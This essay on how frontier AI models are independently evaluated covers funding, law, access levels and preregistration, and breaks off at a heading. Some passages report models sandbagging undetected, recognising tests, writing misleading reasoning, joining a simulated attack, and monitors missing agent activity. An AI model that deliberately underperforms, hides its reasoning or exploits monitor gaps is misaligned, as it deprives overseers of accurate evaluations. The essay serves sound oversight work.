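Governments can appoint evaluators themselves. In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation for weapons in the US Department of Defense. Until then, the armed services had largely judged the weapons they wanted to buy. Members of Congress complained that the tests were unrealistic and that bad results did not reach the people deciding whether to start production.

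The president appoints the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation with the Senate's consent. The director reports to the defence secretary and Congress without going through the officials who buy weapons. The armed services run most tests, but the director's office must approve their plans for major weapons. Full production can't begin until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions. The law generally keeps the manufacturer's employees out of these tests.

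In 1985, the defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, after tests that the new office had monitored. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on the gun, but he said its marginal improvements were not worth the additional cost. An AI evaluator would have a similar advantage if a release had to wait for its report.

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, then defence secretary, cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work and functions the law did not require, and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee important programmes properly.

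Hegseth could do this without repealing the law because, although Congress had made the office independent of the people who buy weapons, the defence secretary still controlled its staff. A government evaluator of AI could face the same problem if ministers wanted a model released quickly. Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting the body that approves AI evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and government pay caps, possibly by placing it outside government.

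### Who pays for AI evaluations now

METR depends on donors because it refuses fees. According to CNBC, it received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, less than a fifth of the commitments it raised in six months of 2026. It still has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Donations mean that METR doesn't rely on payment from the companies it evaluates, but donors can stop giving, and a donor may own shares in an AI company or hold strong opinions about AI. Readers therefore need to know who the donors are.

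In September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, which is part of Accenture, is to test safeguards and assess whether models will act in line with human values. Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly because it was important and urgent. It also said there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

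The two companies' other business is a bigger worry than the evaluation fee. Tom's Guide reports that their joint business group began with a partnership announced in December 2025, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture is large enough to afford to lose the evaluation contract, an advantage over a small nonprofit. But a harsh report might also endanger the rest of the partnership, much as Andersen would have risked its consulting work by challenging Enron. A group of evaluators said in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would probably not meet.

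Since then, Anthropic has chosen METR and OpenAI has chosen the four assessors. The developers have paid some of these organisations but not others.

Evaluators can also raise venture capital. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models perform professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Such funding may free an evaluator from relying on developers' fees for a while, but investors will eventually want revenue, and developers are obvious customers.

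### Pooled funds, levies and other remedies

Some of the proposals change who pays, while others change who chooses or limit personal ties. They fail in different ways:

| Arrangement | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that selects evaluators | A developer rewarding a lenient evaluator with another contract | Companies can stop contributing if the fund is voluntary |
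| Levy set by law | A developer withholding money after a bad report | It does not stop the developer choosing the evaluator |
| Random assignment | Shopping for an evaluator | It needs more than one qualified candidate |
| Rotation | Long dependence on one client | The evaluator leaves just as it learns how the company works |
| Cooling-off period | Rewarding an evaluator with a job | It may put experts off a small field |
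| Government appointment | The developer's control over selection | Ministers may press for a convenient result or cut the budget |

Koivula and Tlaie want leading developers to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund that would select and pay evaluators. On their figures, this would raise about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to the audit fees of large American companies. A levy on capital spending would need careful wording, because a developer that rents computers may have much less capital spending than one that builds data centres.

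Kalkar and colleagues propose making contributions compulsory by law. A separately governed administrator would assign the work, and a committee would oversee its choices. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or without the right expertise, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable finding or for discovering more failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto.

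Some precedents are less independent than they look. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board will need more money to continue. American public companies pay a compulsory fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. Kalkar and colleagues offer this as a model for a pooled fund, but the fee pays for the inspectors, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

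British financial regulation more clearly separates choosing a reviewer from paying for one. The Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a firm and choose the reviewer, while the firm pays. It can also let the firm appoint the reviewer, which loses part of the benefit of this separation. An AI regulator with the same power could order a review after an incident without first setting up a permanent fund.

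Rotating evaluators won't do much if the developer chooses each successor, since Gujarat already required rotation when its auditors were inventing readings. Britain requires listed companies to put their audit out to tender every 10 years and to change auditor after 20. After Enron, three former heads of the American financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it.

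Congress adopted a cooling-off rule for auditors. If a member of a firm's audit team takes certain senior finance jobs at a company, the firm can't audit that company for a year. A similar rule for AI evaluators would reduce the temptation to impress a future employer. But it could also deter good candidates, since developers employ many of the people who know how to do the work. Paid leave between jobs would ease this problem, at some cost to the fund. Share ownership is simpler to deal with. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators stand aside if they or their immediate family own equity in the company being evaluated.

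### What American law requires of evaluators

Several states have passed laws on AI evaluators, and some of them use the term "independent verification organisation" for a body that the state has approved. The table follows Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the laws and CNBC's account of the White House accord, as of October 2026:

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo evaluation | Who may evaluate |
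|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Nobody | Organisations can seek state approval by showing expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | Nobody; it covers auditors | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
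| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Organisations licensed through the Commerce Department |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement of September 2026 | Nobody | The company finds its own "independent external auditor or evaluator" |

Only the Illinois law already requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits, and who can pay the auditor will depend on how the state interprets "financially independent". Under American financial regulation, auditors count as independent even though their clients pay them, as long as they avoid conflicts such as owning the client's shares. If Illinois takes the same view, a developer could hire its own auditor. A stricter reading would rule out any auditor paid by the developer, including Faculty, which Anthropic pays, and someone else would have to fund the audits.

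California's two laws may improve the supply of evaluators without creating demand for them. The companies had little reason to object. Anthropic supported both bills in August. OpenAI endorsed them on the day the governor signed them, but said it would prefer that independent technical assessments be required at the federal level.

The FRONTIER Act would create such a requirement, and an OpenAI executive has said the company supports its provision for licensed evaluators. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the bill. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the big laboratories for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". His concern is reasonable, but licensing alone won't prevent rubber-stamping, since every auditor in Gujarat had a licence. The licensing body would also need to assign evaluators, or at least repeat some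 of their tests and withdraw licences from those whose results it can't reproduce.

Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five approved organisations, and a company that passes their evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to prefer lenient evaluators. A federal draft from June 2026 would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would stop developers from using lawsuits to punish critical reports, but it would also protect careless evaluators.

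The one-page accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. But it is voluntary, so in practice the company also decides what counts as independent evaluation.

### When few evaluators are qualified

There may be too few evaluators for random assignment to be practical. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. By contrast, Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and say it overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and the evaluators developers already hire. A poorly qualified evaluator can also do harm by failing to notice that a model is dangerous.

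So evaluators have to qualify before they enter the lottery. The list need not be long, since even a coin toss between two qualified candidates breaks the link between pleasing the developer and getting the next job. There could also be a separate draw for each subject, because a group that can test knowledge of biology may be bad at hacking. Where no single body can cover everything, Kalkar and colleagues would let several work together, with one of them accountable for the result.

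Learning how a developer's systems work takes time, and drawing a new evaluator every year would waste much of it. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest assignments longer than a year in complex settings. A fixed term of, say, three years would let an evaluator build knowledge without worrying about annual renewal, as long as the developer couldn't end the term early.

Only one group in the world may be competent to run some tests, which makes random assignment impossible. An outside fund could still guarantee that group's budget for several years and pay a second team to repeat a random sample of its tests. Repeating a documented test usually takes less expertise than inventing it, so the second team doesn't need to be as specialised.

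The number of available evaluators also depends on what the work pays. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat scheme than it could use, probably because it offered better terms than most factories did. A fund for AI could also attract new evaluators by offering better terms, though they would need time to train. Until then, developers could publish a list of the evaluators they consider qualified and let an outside body choose from it. Developers would still influence who was on the list, but they could no longer promise any one evaluator the next contract.

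## What evaluators are allowed to see and test

Even an evaluator with a guaranteed budget can report only on what the developer lets it examine. Testing a chatbot through the public website shows how it answers customers, but not what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model or whether the company would notice if one of its own AI agents misbehaved. Evaluators need a different kind of access to assess each of these.

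### Claims and the access they need

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | How the model treats customers, with its refusals and filters in place | What it could do without those safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | How capable the model is when it doesn't refuse | Whether better prompts or more training would bring out further abilities |
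| Reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem) | Whether a failure came from refusal, a mistake or lack of ability | Whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that ordinary prompts miss | Whether the extra training revealed an ability or taught it |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and internal activity | Signs of hidden abilities or deception | How to interpret those signs |
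| Training checkpoints (copies saved during training) | When a behaviour appeared, and whether it later vanished from view | How the company uses the finished model |
| Internal systems | Whether monitoring and containment work in practice | Whether staff act on the alarms |
| Staff | Unwritten practices, doubts and disagreements | Whether people are accurate and frank |
| Documents | What the company tested and decided | What the documents leave out |

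When a public model declines to help with a cyberattack, an evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the skill or has learned to refuse. Testing a version without safeguards shows which is true, and comparing the two versions shows how much protection the safeguards add. The evaluator also needs to know which version it tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer could submit one version for testing and release another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would expose a swap without revealing how the model works.

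Reasoning traces are useful, but they are becoming harder to trust. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that Astra, when prompted, can deliberately do badly on a test without alerting the monitors built to catch this. It also cites an error at Anthropic that made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good.

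Access to checkpoints helps evaluators because a finished model may no longer show behaviour that an earlier copy showed. During one phase of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can also learn to stop writing such thoughts down, and an evaluator who sees only the final version will then find no written sign of them.

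Evaluators can't verify a company's claims about its own safeguards by testing the model alone. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator could have confirmed the percentage from documents without discovering this gap, because the figure does not show which activity the monitors missed.

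### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups access into three levels, each combining access to the model, time and information about the model.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers only, but with versions without safeguards, checkpoints and reasoning traces | The model's standing instructions, topics in its training data, how its filters work, and the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
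| AL2, "grey-box" | AL1 plus fine-tuning, the probability of each word the model might produce, and the filters' responses | AL1 plus detailed methods for the developer's tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | AL2 plus the model's full internal activity, fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator sets, and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

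Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 today. They found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, though they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

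Many evaluations fall short even of AL1. The British government's institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had four days with Astra. A single level can also mislead, since a developer may allow fine-tuning but share almost no documents. Evaluators should therefore list the access they had as well as naming a level.

In an invented example, a developer claims that its new model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer considers a model dangerous if it completes at least 20 of 100 realistic hacking tasks.

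An evaluator using the public product sees the model complete three tasks, but most of the failures are refusals. At AL1, the evaluator switches to a version without safeguards, which completes 12. The reasoning traces show the model trying sensible methods and getting stuck, so the claim looks sound.

At AL2 the evaluator fine-tunes the model on several hundred solved tasks, none of them from the test, and the score rises to 34. To check whether this training taught the model to hack, the evaluator gives the same training to the company's previous model, which improves only from 11 to 14. The training alone probably doesn't explain the new model's gain, though a stronger model may also learn faster. Either way, it no longer looks safe to conclude that the new model can't hack.

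At AL3 the evaluator could examine the model's internal activity during the AL1 test for signs that it had recognised the test and held back. If there were such signs, the model would be deceptive as well as capable. Otherwise, ordinary prompts had probably failed to bring out the ability.

The developer could fairly reply that customers can't remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model. That would support the narrower claim that the public product doesn't carry out such attacks as long as the safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights.

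Tests of behaviour can also miss problems. Apollo worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception partly because it recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe problem in a model nicknamed Hacker-Opus, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

Deeper access can also help evaluators establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If they can rerun tests and read the developer's methods, they are less likely to mistake a fault in the test for such an ability.

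### Time, computing power and speed limits

A developer can grant generous access but make it nearly useless by setting a tight deadline. According to Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They rely instead on standard prompts and public question sets, which mostly catch obvious problems. Extra documents don't help much either if evaluators don't have time to read them.

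Limits on tokens per minute can further reduce how much testing an evaluator has time for. Suppose an evaluator wants 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt uses 5 million tokens, for a total of 10 billion. At 1 million tokens a minute, this would take almost seven days nonstop, too long for an evaluator with five business days. At 40 million a minute, the limit OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood, it would take about four hours.

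Fewer attempts make the results less precise, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many attempts. Deeper access can save time. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, 100 attempts will measure that rate to within about 9 percentage points. An evaluator that can see the probability the model gives to each answer can read off the 30% directly.

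A longer evaluation requires more support from the developer's staff and may delay a release. The developer may also change the model during the evaluation, so that the tested version differs from the one customers get. Evaluators could start early and repeat their most important tests on the final version, but only if the developer lets them keep their access.

### Working inside the company

Jacob Charnock, who led the work on access levels, also led the September 2026 proposal for embedded assessment. Charnock and colleagues argue that testing a model from outside reveals little about how a company uses and controls its own AI agents. They set out seven questions for developers and evaluators to settle before they start:

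| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Any system or practice that affects risk | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models behave as intended throughout training and use |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, so that evaluators can check one against another |
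| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Always present, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What are the terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
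| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government if the company fails to act |

The central rule is access parity, which means that an evaluator should be able to see and do what the developer's own staff can when they carry out a similar risk assessment. If the evaluation is about the model's behaviour, the evaluator should have the same access as a senior researcher. The developer should grant requests for further access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must give to the evaluator.

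If a company must give reasons for refusing a request, the evaluator can act on them. If the company says that a log contains customers' data, the evaluator can ask for a sample with the names removed. If it refuses five requests about the same system, each time citing security, the evaluator can report the pattern.

The weakness of parity is that evaluators get no more access than the staff they are matched with. OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not run the model behind the attack on Hugging Face, so parity would not have let METR and Redwood run it either. A company could also keep embarrassing material from evaluators by keeping it from its own risk team. The right to request more access therefore matters at least as much as parity.

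The argument for a continuous presence is that companies change their models, monitoring and permissions all the time, so a favourable report can soon be out of date. If the developer decides when to invite evaluators, it may choose times when it expects good results. Other industries already have resident inspectors. America's nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two at every plant.

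METR's 2026 pilot at Anthropic showed that an outsider working inside a company can find weaknesses in its safeguards that the company did not know about. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits of embedded assessment "substantially outweigh" the risks, but they had very few cases in AI to judge from. They know of no trial that covered security controls on internal agents. Continuous assessment would also need many more evaluators. Where evaluators can't stay permanently, they propose regular visits with no fixed end date and extra visits after incidents.

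### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties, and developers can sign it or comply in another way.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as well as their own staff, will test their models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed this commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, for example to reasoning traces, internal activity and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats at least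 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum the Code requires, but accept that others may interpret the Code differently.

Evaluators count as independent under the Code if they don't depend on the developer for their finances, operations or management, and the developer doesn't control their conclusions. A developer can pay an evaluator without making it financially dependent, so a firm as large as Accenture might still qualify.

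Signatories don't need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmark tests, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, the signatory must not know of any other difference likely to raise the risk materially.

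This exception sensibly avoids wasting scarce evaluators' time on full tests of similar models. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gave the example of a developer that trains three sizes of model together, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. But the speaker also called the clause "pretty broad ranging", and the developer itself compares the new model with the reference model. The reference model can be one released before the Code appeared, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. That model may never have had an outside evaluation. Quick benchmarks could also miss abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, as in the hacking example.

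The Code also excuses developers that can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. A search might fail because so few evaluators are available, but it could also fail because the developer offered only four days for the evaluation and a contract no serious evaluator would sign. Regulators should therefore ask to see the offer.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model without the developer's invitation, either when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. It may also "appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf" (quoted in Bucknall et al.), in which case the developer would choose neither the evaluator nor the questions.

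According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission will need expertise to use them well. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for faster, better-paid technical hiring. Article 92 lets the Commission investigate particular models, so it can't replace routine testing before every release.

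### Research without the developer's permission

Researchers who work without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued, because finding flaws can mean trying to get past a model's refusals, which may break the company's terms of use.

A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. The American cybersecurity agency CISA already recommends that organisations make this promise to people who look for flaws in their software. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed the same for AI, together with a technical safe harbour to protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Without the technical safe harbour, a company that had promised not to sue could still end a study by suspending the researcher's account.

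Under a safe harbour, a developer can still punish its critics if it alone decides who acted in good faith. Its promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or third parties whose systems a test damages. And a safe harbour doesn't give researchers a version of the model without safeguards.

Invited evaluators also need legal protection, because testing live security systems can look like attacking them. The September proposal would put a safe harbour in their contract, covering the agreed tests and the reporting of results. Without it, evaluators might test less or soften their conclusions for fear of being sued.

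### Protecting the model from evaluators and the tests from developers

Remote evaluators need passwords or access keys, which attackers can steal, as they did from METR. Even limited access can reveal secrets, since researchers have worked out details of a model's internal structure from the probabilities it gives to words. Evaluators who work inside a company may overhear its plans or learn how its engineers solve problems.

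Having evaluators work on supervised premises addresses much of the security concern. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts inspect the other side's source code on computers that side provides and can't take copies away. An AI company could likewise provide its own laptops, log what evaluators do and keep the model on its own machines. Security may therefore be a reason to bring evaluators into the building for the most sensitive tests.

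Companies can also vet evaluators and make them wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, evaluators could pose less risk to trade secrets than employees, who can sometimes move straight to a rival. No contract can make evaluators forget what they have learned, but companies accept the same risk with their own staff.

Security rules can also give the developer too much control. If its lawyers read evaluators' notes before the notes leave the building, the developer may learn what the evaluators suspect and which employees talked to them. A neutral third party could hold the notes instead.

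Evaluators also have information to keep from developers. A developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them, and a high score would then mean very little. Knowing how a test is run can be enough to cheat on it. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to recognise an official emissions test and control their emissions properly only during the test.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of mutual privacy. Let P be the information each side wants to keep private and R the information it requires from the other. The problem exists when

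P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer) ≠ ∅.

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator may want to inspect the model's internal activity, while the developer wants proof that the evaluator isn't misusing the model. The developer can get that proof most easily by watching every query, but this exposes the test. Some developers offer not to keep the queries, but evaluators may have no way to check. The creators of the reasoning test ARC-AGI therefore gave o3 only a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

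One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer would load an encrypted model and the evaluator would load encrypted questions. Both would approve the program that runs the test, and the enclave would release only the agreed results.

The technology was still immature when Bucknall and colleagues reviewed it in 2025. An early demonstration could run only benchmark tests, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, though not its weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it, could also help, but existing schemes for AI audits let the developer see the whole test. An intermediary could instead hold both the model and the questions, which would require no new technology. Developers would have to give up some control,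 and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

Keeping methods secret from the developer can also weaken the evaluation. After METR's early work on Claude in 2023, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour had they known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide most of that help by giving evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows. Their reply is most persuasive for fixed sets of questions, which lose their value once they leak, and less so for open-ended investigations, where evaluators have to talk to staff anyway.

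### When evaluators grow close to staff

Evaluators with employee-like access work every day with people who built the system and mostly believe in it. They pick up the company's vocabulary, its idea of a realistic attack and its explanations for odd results. Much of this will be correct, and they need it to do the job. But if they hear every explanation from the same few people, they may start to treat the company's assumptions as facts.

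An evaluator who has watched staff dismiss a hundred false alarms may be quick to dismiss the next one, even if nobody pressures them to. Diane Vaughan describes shuttle engineers gradually coming to accept O-ring damage in much the same way. It is also unpleasant to write that a friend's work is dangerous.

The developer's staff are the most likely to know what is wrong, as the engineers at Morton Thiokol did before the Challenger launch. Embedded evaluators can hear their concerns in conversation, but some employees may censor themselves or move awkward discussions to channels that evaluators can't see.

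Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators to limit familiarity, although this means losing some experience. The embedded assessments completed by September 2026 lasted only days or weeks, too short to show how quickly evaluators' views might drift. Where there are too few people to rotate, the proposal is for colleagues who don't work inside the company to review the findings regularly. To review them properly, these colleagues need a contract that lets them see the underlying evidence as well as the embedded team's account of it.

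## Setting the questions before hearing the developer's account

Rotation and outside reviewers help when evaluators have already absorbed a company's assumptions. Evaluators can make this less likely by deciding what to ask, and what would count as an answer, before the company tells them what it expects them to find.

### Confirming the developer's work or testing it another way

Suppose a developer wants to use a new model as a coding agent inside its own systems, where a second program, called a monitor, raises an alarm if the agent misbehaves. The developer has staged 300 attacks, and the monitor caught 97% of them. The developer asks an outside evaluator whether this result is sound. The evaluator reruns the test, also gets 97%, and reports that the developer's figure is correct.

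But the company wrote the 300 attacks itself, probably based on the kinds it had in mind when it built the monitor. An evaluator who instead asked how an agent could copy a secret file outside the company might discover that agents also run on machines the monitor doesn't cover. That finding would alarm a board of directors that had been reassured by the results on the 300 attacks, even though the two are consistent.

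*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls checking the developer's own assessment "confirmation". The outsider may rerun tests, ask whether they measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. In a "robustness" assessment, the outsider applies independent methods, which can include attacking the safeguards as a criminal might.

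Confirming a developer's results is useful because rerunning a test can expose scoring errors, and a reviewer may notice that a test meant to measure bioweapons skill actually measures knowledge of textbook microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. But this reasoning is partly circular, because it usually relies on the developer's own tests to show that a model is far from the threshold.

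In the persuasion model, the developer gained its advantage by picking the test, and METR and Redwood could answer only the seven questions agreed with OpenAI. Evaluators should therefore report who wrote each question as well as the answer.

### OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to say which of three claims they are testing: what a model is capable of, whether its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. The claim determines the right harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model. A fair comparison needs a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses, while a capability test needs the strongest harness a skilled user could plausibly build.

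The amount of computing a model can use also affects its score. When the British government's institute raised the budget on a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a score a lower bound and report the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $40 and the model succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $2,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

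Evaluators should also check whether the model cheated, refused, had already seen the answers, faced impossible tasks or deliberately did badly. OpenAI cites Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, in which the model kept answering correctly even when it had reason to think high scores might block its release. But in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test, so this reassuring result should be treated with caution.

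This is good technical advice, and following much of it would make OpenAI's models look more dangerous. But it doesn't cover who should choose the claim or the attacker's budget, whether evaluators should fix their thresholds in advance, or who controls publication, so the developer can keep making those choices. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that the British institute used to test GPT-5.5's safeguards, and the institute's experts devised an attack that worked on all of them.

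OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. That was a central question after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Preregistration

An evaluator can preregister the thresholds and the meaning of every possible result, as well as the question and the main measure, then deposit the document with somebody who can vouch for its date. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes preregistration as best practice for AI. Under its definition, evaluators approve even a draft of the report before they start setting up the model.

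Such a draft might say "The monitor missed __ of 200 attacks" and then give separate conclusions for a high, medium or low number. If the number turned out high, the evaluator could still decide that the attacks had been unrealistic, but readers would see that the evaluator decided this after learning the result.

Psychology provides some evidence of how much this helps. Journals normally decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results. With a registered report, the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data, and promises at that point to publish the study. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals offer this format, and researchers can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval.

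Scheel and colleagues examined the first hypothesis tested in each paper. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) reports that they found support for it in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of registered reports.

Unpublished failures could explain the whole gap only if almost all failures went unpublished. Suppose 44 in every 100 studies succeed, and journals print all of those and a share x of the 56 failures. Then 44/(44 + 56x) = 0.96, so x is about 0.03, or one failure in 30. Some researchers probably also adjusted their hypotheses or analyses until something worked. Researchers may also have chosen registered reports for ideas they doubted, and Scheel's team counted partial support in ordinary papers as positive.

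Preregistration without a promise to publish may achieve much less. Van den Akker and colleagues left out registered reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was almost the same, at 69% and 68%, but the preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116.

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers counted only planned hypotheses in one group and nearly every reported result in the other. But it suggests that much of the effect of registered reports comes from the promise to publish and the editor's control over changes. An AI evaluator who files a plan but still needs the developer's permission to publish has neither of these protections.

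### Sequential unmasking

Even with a fixed plan, a briefing can change how evaluators interpret ambiguous evidence. Forensic scientists know this problem from fingerprint analysis. In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent American, and other experts confirmed the match.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this mistake to test five experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point within a year, without knowing when. A colleague then showed each expert a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match about five years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched.

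Although the experts were told to ignore the background story, three now said the prints definitely did not match, and a fourth said there was too little information to decide. Only one gave the same answer as before.

With so few people, the true rate of such reversals could be from about 28% to 99%. The story was also unusually strong, and no comparison group re-examined old prints without a story, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changes. In a follow-up, six experts made 48 decisions on prints from their old cases, some with potentially biasing information and some without. Six of the 48 decisions differed from the expert's earlier one, most often when the pair was difficult and the expert had information about the case, such as a confession. Two of the six experts were consistent.

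A number can have a similar effect. In an experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with possible matches. They judged a face more similar if they believed the software had given it a high score, although the scores were random. A developer's test results could sway an evaluator in the same way.

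*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner first studies the print from the crime scene on its own, records its features and says how confident they are. They see the suspect's print only after that. The procedure limits how far they can revise the first analysis, and they must document any change.

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the idea to expert decisions in general. Experts begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) stresses that the aim is to put relevant information in a better order, not to withhold it. He also thinks investigators should form a hypothesis from the evidence before they hear anyone else's, because willpower does not protect people from bias.

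The fingerprint experiments show that context can sway experts, but they did not test whether changing the order in which experts receive information prevents mistakes.

### Blind analysis

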